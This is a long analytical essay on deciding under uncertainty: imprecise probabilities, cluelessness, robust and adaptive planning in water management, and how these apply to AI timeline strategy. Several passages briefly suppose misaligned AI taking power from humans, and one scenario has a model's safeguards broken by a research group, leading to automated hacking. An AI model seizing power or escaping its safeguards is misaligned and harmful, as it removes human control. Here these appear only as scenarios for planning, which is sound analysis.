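On the orthodox Bayesian view, a rational person has a precise probability for every claim. According to Greaves, a defender of this view would answer the worry that these probabilities are arbitrary by saying that people settle on them by whatever means they have, and that two reasonable people may end up with different ones. Each can still act, the defender would say, by doing whatever has the highest expected value.

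Many philosophers think this misdescribes what it is like to have very little evidence. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, discusses an example that Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

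No single probability for black fits both choices. Preferring red to black suggests that black has a probability below one third. Preferring "black or yellow", which has a probability of two thirds, to "red or yellow" suggests that yellow's probability is also below one third, which would put black's above one third. A strict Bayesian concludes that these people are making a mistake. Others reply that it is reasonable to prefer known odds to unknown ones.

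The alternative is imprecise credence, which represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a group of avatars, each with its own precise opinions. The person has no single underlying best guess. For the urn, the set would contain every probability of black from zero to two thirds. The statistician Peter Walley holds that beliefs should be indeterminate where there is little evidence, "to reflect the lack of information". Elga (2010) quotes him in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* before arguing against him.

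Planning with a set of probability functions requires a different decision rule, because an action can have a different expected value under each function. Mogensen examines a rule called maximality, which permits an action if no single alternative has a higher expected value under every function in the set. Suppose a foundation considers only two scenarios, early and late AI, and its probabilities for early AI range from 30 to 70 percent.

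| Action | If AI is early | If AI is late | Expected value at 30% | Expected value at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 100 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Long-term training | 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Mixture | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Training beats the mixture at 30 percent, and emergency measures beat it at 70 percent. No option beats any of these three at every probability in the range, so all three are permissible. If the range were 40 to 60 percent, the two specialised actions would score at most 60 points, so only the mixture would be permissible. A set of probabilities can therefore give a clear answer only if the evidence keeps it narrow enough.

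Other rules give different answers. Under one, the foundation should choose the action whose lowest expected value is highest, which is the mixture. Mogensen thinks this rule is far too pessimistic because it requires everyone to act as if the worst estimate were correct. A much stricter rule, which Greaves considers, permits an action only if no alternative has a higher expected value under any probability function. Here it would forbid all three actions.

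A further rule permits only actions that are best on at least one probability function in the set. Mogensen calls this the liberal rule, while Greaves uses "liberal" for maximality. This rule and maximality give different results if the mixture scores only 45 points in each scenario. On every function, the better specialised action then has an expected score of at least 50, so the mixture is never best and the further rule excludes it. Maximality permits the mixture because neither specialised action beats it on every function.

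### Two bets and a sure five dollars

Elga argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. He considers two bets on the same claim, offered one right after the other. Bet A pays $15 if the claim is false and costs $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a $5 gain, so refusing both seems irrational.

If *p* is the probability of the claim, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*p* dollars and bet B of 25*p* − 10. Bet A's expected value is positive when *p* is below 60 percent and bet B's when *p* is above 40 percent, so a person with a precise probability will always want at least one of them. For someone whose probabilities range from 30 to 70 percent, the expected value of each bet ranges from minus $2.50 to plus $7.50. Maximality permits this person to turn down both bets, one after the other,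 even though taking both would guarantee $5.

One response is to apply the rule to whole plans. Accepting both bets is worth $5 more than refusing both on every probability function in the set, so maximality rules out the plan of refusing both. But once bet A is no longer available, the person faces bet B alone and again seems free to refuse it. Defenders of imprecise credence have to say either that two choices can each be rational while the pair is not, or that an earlier refusal changes what is rational later. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, finds an acceptable rule that gives the right result in Elga's case, but then constructs a more complex puzzle that is harder to solve.

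The puzzle shows that a planner with a set of probabilities needs to remember earlier choices. Otherwise, a foundation could refuse emergency measures one year because they might not be worth it, refuse training the next year for the same reason, and end up having made no preparations.

### Is a range any less arbitrary?

A probability range such as 30 to 70 percent can be criticized as arbitrary, just as a single estimate of 50 percent can. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni accepts that the ends of the range are arbitrary, because beliefs are vaguer than any formal description of them. He argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number, and that having to make some choices arbitrarily is no reason to make all of them that way.

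This reply works only when the decision doesn't depend on where the range ends. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* points out that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, and that the most extreme ones, which are the hardest to justify including, can determine what maximality permits. For the foundation, only the mixture is permissible if the range is 36 to 64 percent, but emergency measures are permissible too if it is 34 to 66 percent. Over that wider range, emergency measures beat the mixture by at most one point and can fall 31 points behind it, so it is hard to believe that two more percentage points at each end should make them permissible.

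One could weight the probability functions in the set so that the extreme ones count for little, but averaging them by those weights produces a single probability again. DiGiovanni replies that people usually have no better basis for the weights than for the original probabilities. People could name a single number if forced to, but that doesn't make it their actual belief.

Forecasting records are the best evidence for using precise probabilities. Lewis, whom DiGiovanni quotes, argues that people who give precise answers to hard geopolitical questions do better than chance, so their guesses about which actions do more good probably contain information too. DiGiovanni replies that nobody knows how well this skill carries over to questions about a civilisation transformed by superintelligence, and that the record doesn't show how many decimal places are useful.

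Both points seem right, but they apply to different questions. Forecasters have a record on questions fairly similar to when AI will pass a stated milestone, and people will eventually be able to check those forecasts. Nobody will be able to score a forecast of how a grant made in 2026 affects the next thousand years. A planner can therefore reasonably use fairly precise probabilities for milestone dates and much wider ranges for distant consequences.

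### Cluelessness

Greaves's paper is about those distant consequences. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children are conceived, and the effects spread through all later history. These effects are almost certain to matter more than the help itself, and we can't predict them. But this kind of ignorance, which Greaves calls simple, needn't trouble anyone who goes by expected value, because the possibilities cancel out. Helping the lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but walking past might also lead to one, by an exactly matching chain of events.

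A person choosing between two actions faces complex cluelessness if there are reasons to think the unforeseeable effects of one would tend to be much better, different reasons to think the same of the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness and argues that the problem is worse than she believes.

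Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save, but leave out the effects on population size, which could be larger than the direct benefit and could be good or bad. There are serious arguments on both sides, and they aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference gives no reason to treat them as equal.

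Mogensen combines this example with maximality. He compares the bednet charity, whose nets cost about $4.50 each, with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. The comparison is easy on direct effects alone. But more people could mean more innovation or more damage to the environment, and even a tiny change in the risk of human extinction could outweigh everything else. If just one reasonable function in the set favours the wish charity, maximality permits donating to either.

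He can't prove that the set must be so wide, and says his argument rests largely on intuition. He is even inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he lacks a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain the long-term effects are.

Decisions about AI can have the same structure. DiGiovanni considers whether campaigning for a pause in AI development would lower the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. A pause could give safety research time to catch up. But it could also hold back only the cautious companies, or let unused computing power build up for a faster race later. *A note against the maximality rule* gives 45 to 65 percent as an example range for the probability that a pause would help.

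Someone who thought the probability was exactly 50 percent would change their mind on the slightest new evidence, such as a few thousand more signatures on an open letter. The same evidence would not sway someone whose estimate was a range that included 50 percent, because the whole range would have to rise above 50 percent. More research may therefore fail to settle a question if it reduces only some of the relevant uncertainties.

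An obvious objection to maximality is that it permits too much. DiGiovanni attributes this to the goal being pursued, not to the rule. No plausible set of probabilities makes it safer to walk blindly into traffic than to use the pavement, so the rule gives sensible guidance to people with ordinary aims. It stops being a useful guide for someone who wants to improve everything that will ever happen to anyone. They can still choose among the permitted actions on other grounds, such as keeping promises or ending a present injustice.

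Greaves is less sure that the problem is special. Decisions about which job to take, whether to have children or whether to take a country to war also involve good reasons on each side and no standard way to weigh them. Most people accept some arbitrariness in these decisions, and she regards constant paralysis over them as close to an illness. Either people who feel clueless about charity are overreacting in the same way, or philosophers haven't yet found what makes decisions about charity so uncomfortable.

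### Outcomes nobody has thought of

All these methods assume that the planner can list the scenarios, but the most important ones are often missing. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) distinguishes two ways this happens. The planner never thinks of some outcomes, and describes others too coarsely to evaluate them. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a world where the AI destroys everything of value and one where it leaves humans a small share of the universe.

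Adding a scenario called "everything else" completes the list, but the planner still has to give it a value. DiGiovanni argues that the unknown effects of two actions needn't cancel out the way they do in the case of the old lady, because people don't discover possibilities at random. Someone who likes to act will think of ways an intervention could help, while a cautious person will think of ways it could go wrong. A campaigner for the welfare of AI systems may later realise that public sympathy could make it easier for a dangerous AI to gain power. The campaigner then has reason to suspect that there are other undiscovered drawbacks, but doesn't know how many there are or how serious they are.

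He proposes calculating an action's expected value under every reasonable way of filling in the coarse descriptions, and preferring it to another only if its expected value is higher every time. His example is work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. He assumes this work could do anything from reducing the chance that AI takes power from humans and spreads into space by two percentage points to increasing it by one. The chance could increase because safety measures might make companies complacent or speed up AI development. From this range and similar ones for other outcomes, he concludes that control work is neither better nor worse than doing nothing in terms of the total good of the universe.

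DiGiovanni says the exact numbers are "pulled out of thin air", which he considers better than inventing more precise ones. But the result depends on accepting that the work might do that much harm. Greaves and William MacAskill, whom he quotes, don't think any plausible degree of imprecision defeats the case for trying to improve the long-term future. They doubt that a reasonable set would include even one probability function on which reducing AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

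General arguments about ignorance can't settle this, because whether a project might do serious harm depends on the project. Publishing a new training method that also makes AI more capable could backfire in an obvious way. It is harder to think of how an emergency plan could backfire while a government keeps it unused until it is needed, though DiGiovanni would reply that failing to think of a way is weak evidence that none exists. The number of unknown effects that matter also depends on the aim. A minister asking whether such a plan would protect the country over the next ten years has far fewer to worry about than someone asking whether it makes the universe better.

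## Plans that work across scenarios or change as evidence arrives

A planner who can't settle on probabilities can instead ask in which futures a plan would fail, and whether another plan would fail in fewer of them. A robust plan does acceptably well across many plausible scenarios, even if it isn't the best plan for any of them. An adaptive plan specifies in advance which observations will change it, and how.

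### Running the analysis backward

In most official planning, experts first agree on assumptions about the future, and analysts then look for the best plan under those assumptions. Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014) argue in *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* that when the future is deeply uncertain, the parties may never agree on the assumptions, or they may agree on a forecast and build something that fails when the forecast turns out wrong. Even professionals tend to be too confident. Between 1993 and 2010, American economists gave ranges that should have contained the next year's economic growth nine times out of ten, but growth fell outside the range in six of the 18 years. Kalra and colleagues recommend first testing the options under many assumptions, then trying to agree on what to do.

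Robust decision making, a method RAND developed around 2000, turns this advice into a procedure. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how it worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California.

The analysts started with the agency's existing 25-year plan from 2005. It relied on pumping 75 percent more groundwater and using seven times as much recycled water, and it did not account for climate change.

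They then ran the plan through a computer model 200 times, each time with different assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology and how well the agency would meet its own targets. The agency counted a run as a failure if the total cost, including any shortages, was at least 20 percent above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 runs.

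Three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures, and only in combination. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10 percent, the share of it that seeped into the ground had to drop by at least 3 percent, and climate change had to reduce imported water more than expected. If any one of these doesn't happen, the plan should do reasonably well.

The agency could revise the plan to deal with that combination. The simplest revision kept the same first steps but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and do more if the gap grew too large. This reduced the failures from 120 to about 30. More recycling and storage of surplus water at the start brought them down to 25.

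Finally, the agency compared the tradeoffs of each version. Making every improvement at once would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out. The agency chose the version with 25 failures. According to Lempert and colleagues, even customers who doubted climate change came to support it, presumably because nobody had asked them to accept a climate forecast first.

In the model, the agency always notices the gap and acts on it, which real agencies may not do. The fall in failures from 120 to 30 means that the risk fell by three quarters only if the 200 runs are about equally likely.

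The same method can show which disagreements matter. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would otherwise pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that two accounted for most of the variation in the results: how likely an attack with losses above $40 billion was, and what share of the uninsured losses Congress would choose to cover. At almost any share above zero, the guarantee saved taxpayers money. Lawmakers could therefore assess the guarantee by judging whether a future Congress would help uninsured owners at all, without predicting how much it would pay.

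Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as helping people manage uncertainty through their choices, since science won't remove all of it in time.

### The plan with the smallest regret

The foundation preparing for early, middle or late AI can compare its actions in each scenario even if it refuses to put probabilities on the three. It can use minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest. It can also set a minimum score and accept any action that reaches it in every scenario, which is a form of satisficing, or settling for what is good enough.

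The table repeats the foundation's invented payoffs and adds a weakened mixture, in case dividing the money works less well than the foundation hoped. Only one of the two mixtures is available at a time. The best action in each scenario scores 100, so an action's regret in that scenario is 100 minus its score. The expected values use Kokotajlo's March 2026 probabilities.

| Action | Early | Middle | Late | Expected value | Largest regret |
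|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 100 | 30 | 0 | 38.5 | 100 |
| New institutions | 10 | 100 | 40 | 52.6 | 90 |
| Long-term training | 0 | 30 | 100 | 47.5 | 100 |
| Original mixture | 65 | 70 | 65 | 66.75 | 35 |
| Weakened mixture | 40 | 45 | 40 | 41.75 | 60 |

With the original mixture, the foundation loses nothing by ignoring probabilities. The mixture has by far the smallest regret, is the only action that scores at least 50 in every scenario, and also has the highest expected value.

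With the weakened mixture, the decision rules no longer lead to the same choice. Its largest regret, 60, is still the lowest of any action, so it remains the choice under minimax regret. But its expected value is almost 11 points below that of new institutions. No action now reaches the minimum score of 50. If the foundation lowers the minimum to 40, only the weakened mixture qualifies, and at 10, new institutions qualify too.

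Not knowing the probabilities doesn't justify the weakened mixture, which the foundation chose by minimax regret. Suppose the foundation instead drew lots among the other three actions, with a 40 percent chance of emergency measures, 25 percent of new institutions and 35 percent of training. Its average score would be 42.5 if AI came early, 47.5 if it came in the middle period and 45 if it came late, which beats the weakened mixture in every scenario. So whatever the true probabilities are, at least one of the three specialised actions has a higher expected value than the weakened mixture.

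In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists 14 common mistakes about timelines, including choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact. Some people turn down a project that would take several years because they imagine how they would feel if AI suddenly made it pointless. He thinks that feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't show that starting the project was wrong in expectation.

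Regret in the table is related to the feeling of regret, although it is calculated as a difference between two scores and a defender of minimax regret could say that Ord is attacking something else. Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes recommended measuring regret in 2003 partly because decision makers want strategies that "in retrospect, will not appear foolish compared to available alternatives". A minister who would lose office over a visible failure has a personal reason to want this, and much more reason than the public, which bears the burden of the minister's caution in every scenario.

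Ord wants the world's combined work on AI to be robust, holding up whether the technology arrives next year or after 2040. But he objects to plans whose only merit is that nobody could be very disappointed by them.

### Hidden probabilities

Most people who use robust decision making look for a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures, rather than strictly applying minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether this approach, which they call robust satisficing, makes sense as a rule of rational choice. They can't judge it by its results, because the methods are recent and the decisions play out over decades.

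They think robust plans are attractive because a plan that is best on a planner's own guess at the probabilities may be terrible on other probabilities that the evidence allows. The rules that philosophers have proposed for acting on a set of probability functions don't fully remove this worry. Under maximality, one unusual function in the set can be enough to make an action permissible. If the planner goes by the lowest expected value, the choice depends entirely on the most pessimistic function. A robust plan would instead have the support of most of the functions in the set.

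But "most" requires a measure of how much of the set supports a plan, and such a measure looks very much like a probability. Counting futures raises the same difficulty. In 1972, Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta pointed out that counting a decision's acceptable outcomes amounts to treating all outcomes as equally likely and caring only about whether each is acceptable.

With the weakened mixture, each specialised action scores at least 50 in one of the three scenarios, so the actions tie if the foundation counts the scenarios in which each one reaches 50. If the foundation splits late AI into "the 2030s" and "after 2040", with the same payoffs in both, training reaches 50 in two of the four scenarios and wins, even though nothing about AI has changed.

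Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial defence of measuring how many probability functions in a set favour a plan. They argue that such a measure is itself a probability only if exactly one member of the set is correct. On a common view of imprecise credence, none is, because the evidence doesn't support anything so precise. They aren't sure how many people this will persuade, and it doesn't help anyone who counts futures instead of functions, since exactly one future will come true.

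They also ask why a planner should count the functions on which a plan is good enough, when Martin Starr proposed in 1966 to count those on which it is best. They answer with an analogy to voting. Suppose that a climate policy combining taxes and subsidies is best on 60 percent of the functions, and taxes alone are best on 40 percent, so the combined policy wins. If the combined policy is then divided into a version with generous subsidies and one with modest subsidies, each may be best on only 30 percent. Taxes alone now win with 40 percent, although some combination is still best on most of the functions. Counting the functions on which each policy is good enough avoids this, because the same function can count for both combined versions and they no longer split the vote. This matters a great deal in planning, because almost any policy can be divided into versions.

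The defence works only if "good enough" doesn't depend on what other options are available, but regret does depend on them. Suppose that, in the case with the weakened mixture, the foundation discovers a risky new project that would score 150 if AI came late, 0 if it came in the middle period and minus 20 if it came early. The project's largest regret is 120, so the foundation doesn't choose it. But the project raises the best available score under late AI to 150, which increases the weakened mixture's largest regret from 60 to 110, while training's stays at 100. Minimax regret now favours training because of a project that the foundation has rejected. Expected value still favours new institutions.

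Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed minimum, especially for catastrophes. In a scenario where every available plan ends in disaster, every plan has zero regret, so a planner who looks only at regret will not see a problem. A fixed minimum would show that all the plans fail and that the planner should look for another.

If a fixed minimum were the only test, a government could choose a climate policy that is worse than another in every future, as long as both meet the minimum. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using the minimum to reject plans and leaving the final choice to other considerations. They also concede that other voting methods, which need no minimum, may turn out to be better, so the case for using one remains open.

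### The exchange over robust plans for AI

In a critique of the AI 2027 model, titotal showed six curves through the same data and ended by advising people to look for plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" about AI, and to avoid actions that could backfire if their beliefs turned out to be badly wrong. Titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on a poor model.

A writer on AI governance praised the critique in a reply on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, but disagreed with its advice. The writer argued that people who change nothing are also betting on a model, an unstated one in which staying in the same job usually works out. Most people are doing almost nothing about AI. If the uncertainty really is extreme, the writer argued, their plans are the fragile ones, and the few who had reacted to AI 2027 by saving less for some years or putting off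 having children were hedging sensibly. The writer said none of these choices was irreversibly damaging, but some couples who put off having children will find that they have waited too long.

The reply also doubted that robust plans exist in AI governance, or that they would be good in any world if they did. What is politically possible in the next two to five years is very different from what is possible over two to five decades. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years might join a state government's policy team or work with the current administration straight away, while someone who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade building expertise in a federal agency. A person who does half of each may do badly on either timeline.

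That describes the weakened mixture, and if the reply is right about governance careers, most people in the field should specialise. But they would still need to weigh the scenarios rather than act on the most vivid one, because the reply also concludes that even rough evidence about the payoffs then becomes very important. The case for specialising also applies mainly to individuals. A government can employ one person for each kind of work, and some measures, such as protecting AI models from theft, may be worth taking at any date.

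Lifland partly agreed with titotal. He thought that, with some exceptions, people shouldn't do things that would backfire badly if AI took a long time to develop. But he thought the advice to make robust plans was hard to follow without at least a rough idea of how likely each scenario is, and he noted that titotal hadn't given a probability for human-level AI by 2030.

Lifland is right that planners need some judgement of likelihood. No plan works in every scenario, and anyone who looks for one that works in all "plausible" scenarios has already judged others implausible. But planners can often manage with much less than a full probability distribution. If the foundation has only the weakened mixture and keeps the ratio between its two later scenarios fixed, emergency measures have the highest expected value once the chance of an early arrival passes about 38 percent. Below that, down to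 well under Kokotajlo's 28 percent, new institutions do. So the foundation's board members don't need to agree on a number, only on whether the chance is above or below 38 percent. They could still disagree about that, since the AI Futures Project's forecasts in November ran from 35 to 65 percent.

A commenter in the same discussion asked which model people should use if AI 2027's was so poor. One answer was a wide collection of models, including some in which progress slows or stops, with very little weight on AI 2027's. Someone else replied that a bad formal model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. Robust decision making fits the idea of a wide collection quite well. Lempert and colleagues use a model to work out what would follow from each set of assumptions, without asking whether it represents reality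 accurately enough to recommend a plan. A model with doubtful inputs can therefore still show where a plan would fail, provided that it includes the possible causes of failure.

### Choosing the tests

A plan can look robust, even after thousands of model runs, because nobody tested it against the scenario that would make it fail. The California agency's first plan left out climate change, and the British government's pandemic planners had no scenario for a coronavirus on the scale of Covid-19.

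Convergence Analysis accepts that there is no one correct set of features for building AI scenarios. The right set depends on the question. The number of combinations also grows so fast as features are added that researchers have to take shortcuts, and each shortcut can cause them to miss something.

Hua and Belfield tested whether regulators could still enforce European competition law under different kinds of AI development. They varied features such as the speed of progress, the number of leading developers, and whether these were companies or states. There were too many combinations to work through, so they mostly varied one feature at a time. This can show which single change would weaken the law, but not which combination would. RAND would have found no serious weakness in the California water plan this way, because high costs arose only when all three factors occurred together.

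Kilian and colleagues kept the combinations but used experts' answers to narrow them down. They surveyed experts on 14 features of the future and used a computer to find four scenarios that matched clusters of answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts. A planner who turned to scenarios because forecasts were unreliable would still be relying on forecasts.

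Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* considers what the company's research would achieve in three scenarios that differ only in how hard it is to make AI safe. If the problem is easy, better safety techniques help developers build beneficial systems. If it is of middling difficulty, those techniques may be how people avoid a catastrophe. If it is close to impossible, the techniques fail, but better ways of measuring safety could show that they have failed and persuade others of the danger. Together, the two kinds of research are useful in all three scenarios, which makes this a small test of robustness. However, the scenarios don't vary when advanced AI arrives or how competitors behave. A company that chooses the scenarios for testing its own strategy also isn't likely to find that it should do something else.

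Other scenario sets mainly describe futures and are meant for readers to test their own plans against. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems. CFG suggests that policymakers use the scenarios to stress-test their policies, and names areas that will need more resilience, including cybersecurity and the economy.

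Testing policies against even one of these scenarios can help show which ones work across different outcomes. In "Plateau", which has two endings, progress levels off and companies release capable models that anyone can download and modify. In the first ending, this keeps prices low and spreads the benefits widely. In the second, a new model has safeguards against misuse, but a research group breaks them in December 2027, and uncensored copies set off a wave of automated hacking. Governments then ban the publication of very large models, but nobody can withdraw the copies already online. Encouraging open models therefore works well in the first ending and very badly in the second. Better cyber defences help in both, since crime rises in the good ending too. A government might reasonably start with the defences and decide about open models separately, knowing that it can't reverse a release.

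Scenario sets also go out of date. In "Plateau", progress has visibly stalled by late 2026, but the time horizons METR measures grew fast that year. Progress may still level off later, but a planner testing a policy against that possibility now has to start the plateau at a higher level and a later date.

### Signposts and triggers on the Colorado River

Since no set of tests will include everything, a planner also needs a way to change course. An adaptive plan specifies signposts, which are the things to monitor, and triggers, which are the readings that require action. It also keeps options open so that planners can still respond usefully when a trigger is reached. For example, a sea wall is a better first step if engineers can raise it later. Kalra and colleagues warn that building one can encourage people to settle behind it, which puts more of them in danger if the sea rises further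 than expected and nobody raises the wall.

One of the largest tests of adaptive plans concerned the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. In 2010 the seven American states that share the river and the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which manages its dams, began to study the next 50 years. Some projections showed the river's flow falling by more than 9 percent, while others showed it rising. The RAND team that worked on the study, quoted in Inkstain's *Plan for a specific bad news future on the Colorado* (2014), considered a strategy designed for any single forecast "not very useful" under these conditions.

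The study combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the dams would operate, to make 23,508 futures. It then looked for conditions in which the system failed, such as when the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, dropped below 1,000 feet above sea level. This became a danger if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and flow during an eight-year drought averaged below 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record.

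The adaptive plans worked from a list of measures in order of cost-effectiveness. Every simulated year, the model checked the levels of the river's two main reservoirs, Lake Mead and Lake Powell, and the river's flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set thresholds, the model started the next measure on the list.

The study and later work by Evan Bloom, one of the RAND analysts, compared these adaptive plans with two that never changed. Carrying on as before did worst in the dry futures, and taking every measure whatever the conditions did worst in the wet ones, where much of the spending was unnecessary. The adaptive plans were better balanced, but none was best in every future. With early triggers, the system failed less often but could cost much more. If the water supply declined, the two lists of measures that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5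 billion a year. A list with more environmental measures cost about $5 billion a year but protected the lake less well.

Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012) report in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* that saving water in cities and on farms and removing salt from groundwater were consistently effective, so they were worth doing whatever happened. Ocean desalination and some other options could wait until more investment proved necessary. In many futures, though, the options considered were not enough. The final choice still depended on how likely a severe decline in supply was. Bloom calculated that if the chance was about 30 percent, the region would probably need more radical changes, such as new pricing or water markets.

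Bloom also examined how quickly a planner would learn which future had arrived. In his example, the planner starts in 2012 with a 50 percent probability of declining supply, 25 percent of a severe decline and 25 percent of anything else. The severe decline occurs, but the flow stays near its historical average until 2020, when it begins to fall. By 2040 the planner has ruled out "anything else" but still isn't certain that the decline is severe. Bloom therefore set the triggers at probabilities well below certainty. In one version of his plan, the region adds 2.1 million acre-feet a year of supply or savings by 2030, then reviews the evidence and, if it is bad enough, aims for more than 3.6 million in the following decade.

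The Bureau of Reclamation has used these methods since 2012, but *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) still described the severity and length of the basin's drought as unexpected.

### A ceiling on AI capability

Ord proposes something similar for AI, a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers the word to "pause" because a pause ends automatically, while a moratorium lasts until somebody makes a compelling case for lifting it. He hasn't decided where to draw the line. One option is a ceiling on capability, which would let companies keep improving their systems until tests showed that they had reached a stated level, and then require them to stop. Another is a limit on how much capability may rise in a year. Either would be an adaptive policy, because a company's duties would depend on what its systems proved able to do. If AI progressed slowly,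 the rule would barely restrict companies for many years.

But Ord also expects the uncertainty about timelines to last until events arrive, when only hurried responses will be possible. This seems to count against any policy that waits for evidence.

The two views are compatible if the trigger doesn't require certainty. The mayor of a town near a volcano can order an evacuation at the first signs of an eruption without knowing the date. This works if the signs come early enough for people to get out and the town has a plan ready. Both conditions are hard to meet for AI.

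Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a human expert a month, or about 170 working hours, and a government needs 18 months after a trigger is reached to enforce a ceiling. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as they did in early 2026, they will double five times in those 18 months. The trigger then has to be 32 times lower than the dangerous level, at about five hours, which the best models passed some time ago. If horizons doubled only every seven months, the trigger could be at about 29 hours. The danger level is invented, but the calculation shows that a planner who wants to avoid forecasting the date still has to forecast how fast horizons will grow. A government that could act in four months could set the trigger at roughly half the dangerous level, even at the faster doubling rate.

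The California water agency planned to check its signposts every five years, which would be far too slow for AI. Ord worries that if AI speeds up its own development, five years of progress could happen in one. Society might then never see the smaller accidents that usually lead people to regulate a technology.

It is also hard to agree on what has been observed. In his essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord compares advanced AI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see clearly from below where it begins, but once they are in the mist they can't say exactly when they entered it. A commenter on the essay expects people to argue for years about whether AI "could take over from humanity", as they have argued about whether human-level AI already exists. Ord replies that a crisper milestone, such as replacing 99 percent of remote jobs, would be easier to check but less relevant, because it might depend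 on whether the law still requires a human for the last 1 percent. A regulator must likewise choose between a trigger that everyone can measure and one that matches the danger. A cautious regulator could set the trigger below the level at which people start to disagree.

Ord accepts that many companies might gather just below the ceiling, ready to race if it were lifted. But he thinks investors could instead lose interest, and the ban could become easier to keep the longer it lasted.

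Much of the work has to come before the trigger, because a government that starts thinking about how to check an agreement only when the ceiling is reached will probably be too late. In the interview, Ord uses a Cold War example to show that good ways of checking can take a long time to think of. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to show each other that they were destroying bombers, and eventually somebody suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could photograph them. For AI chips, Ord mentions inspections, chips that report their location and matched reductions in computing power.

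How much of this preparation is worthwhile depends on the chance that the warning comes in time. Suppose the foundation puts its money into new institutions but keeps an emergency plan ready. Keeping the plan ready lowers the foundation's score by 5 points in every scenario, but using it adds 60 points if AI comes early and the warning arrives in time. With a 28 percent chance of early AI, and ignoring false alarms, the plan is worth keeping if the warning has at least a 30 percent chance of coming in time. If early AI is 50 percent likely, a 17 percent chance is enough. If the chance of a timely warning is lower still, a foundation that is worried about early AI should spend the money on emergency measures now instead of waiting for a warning.
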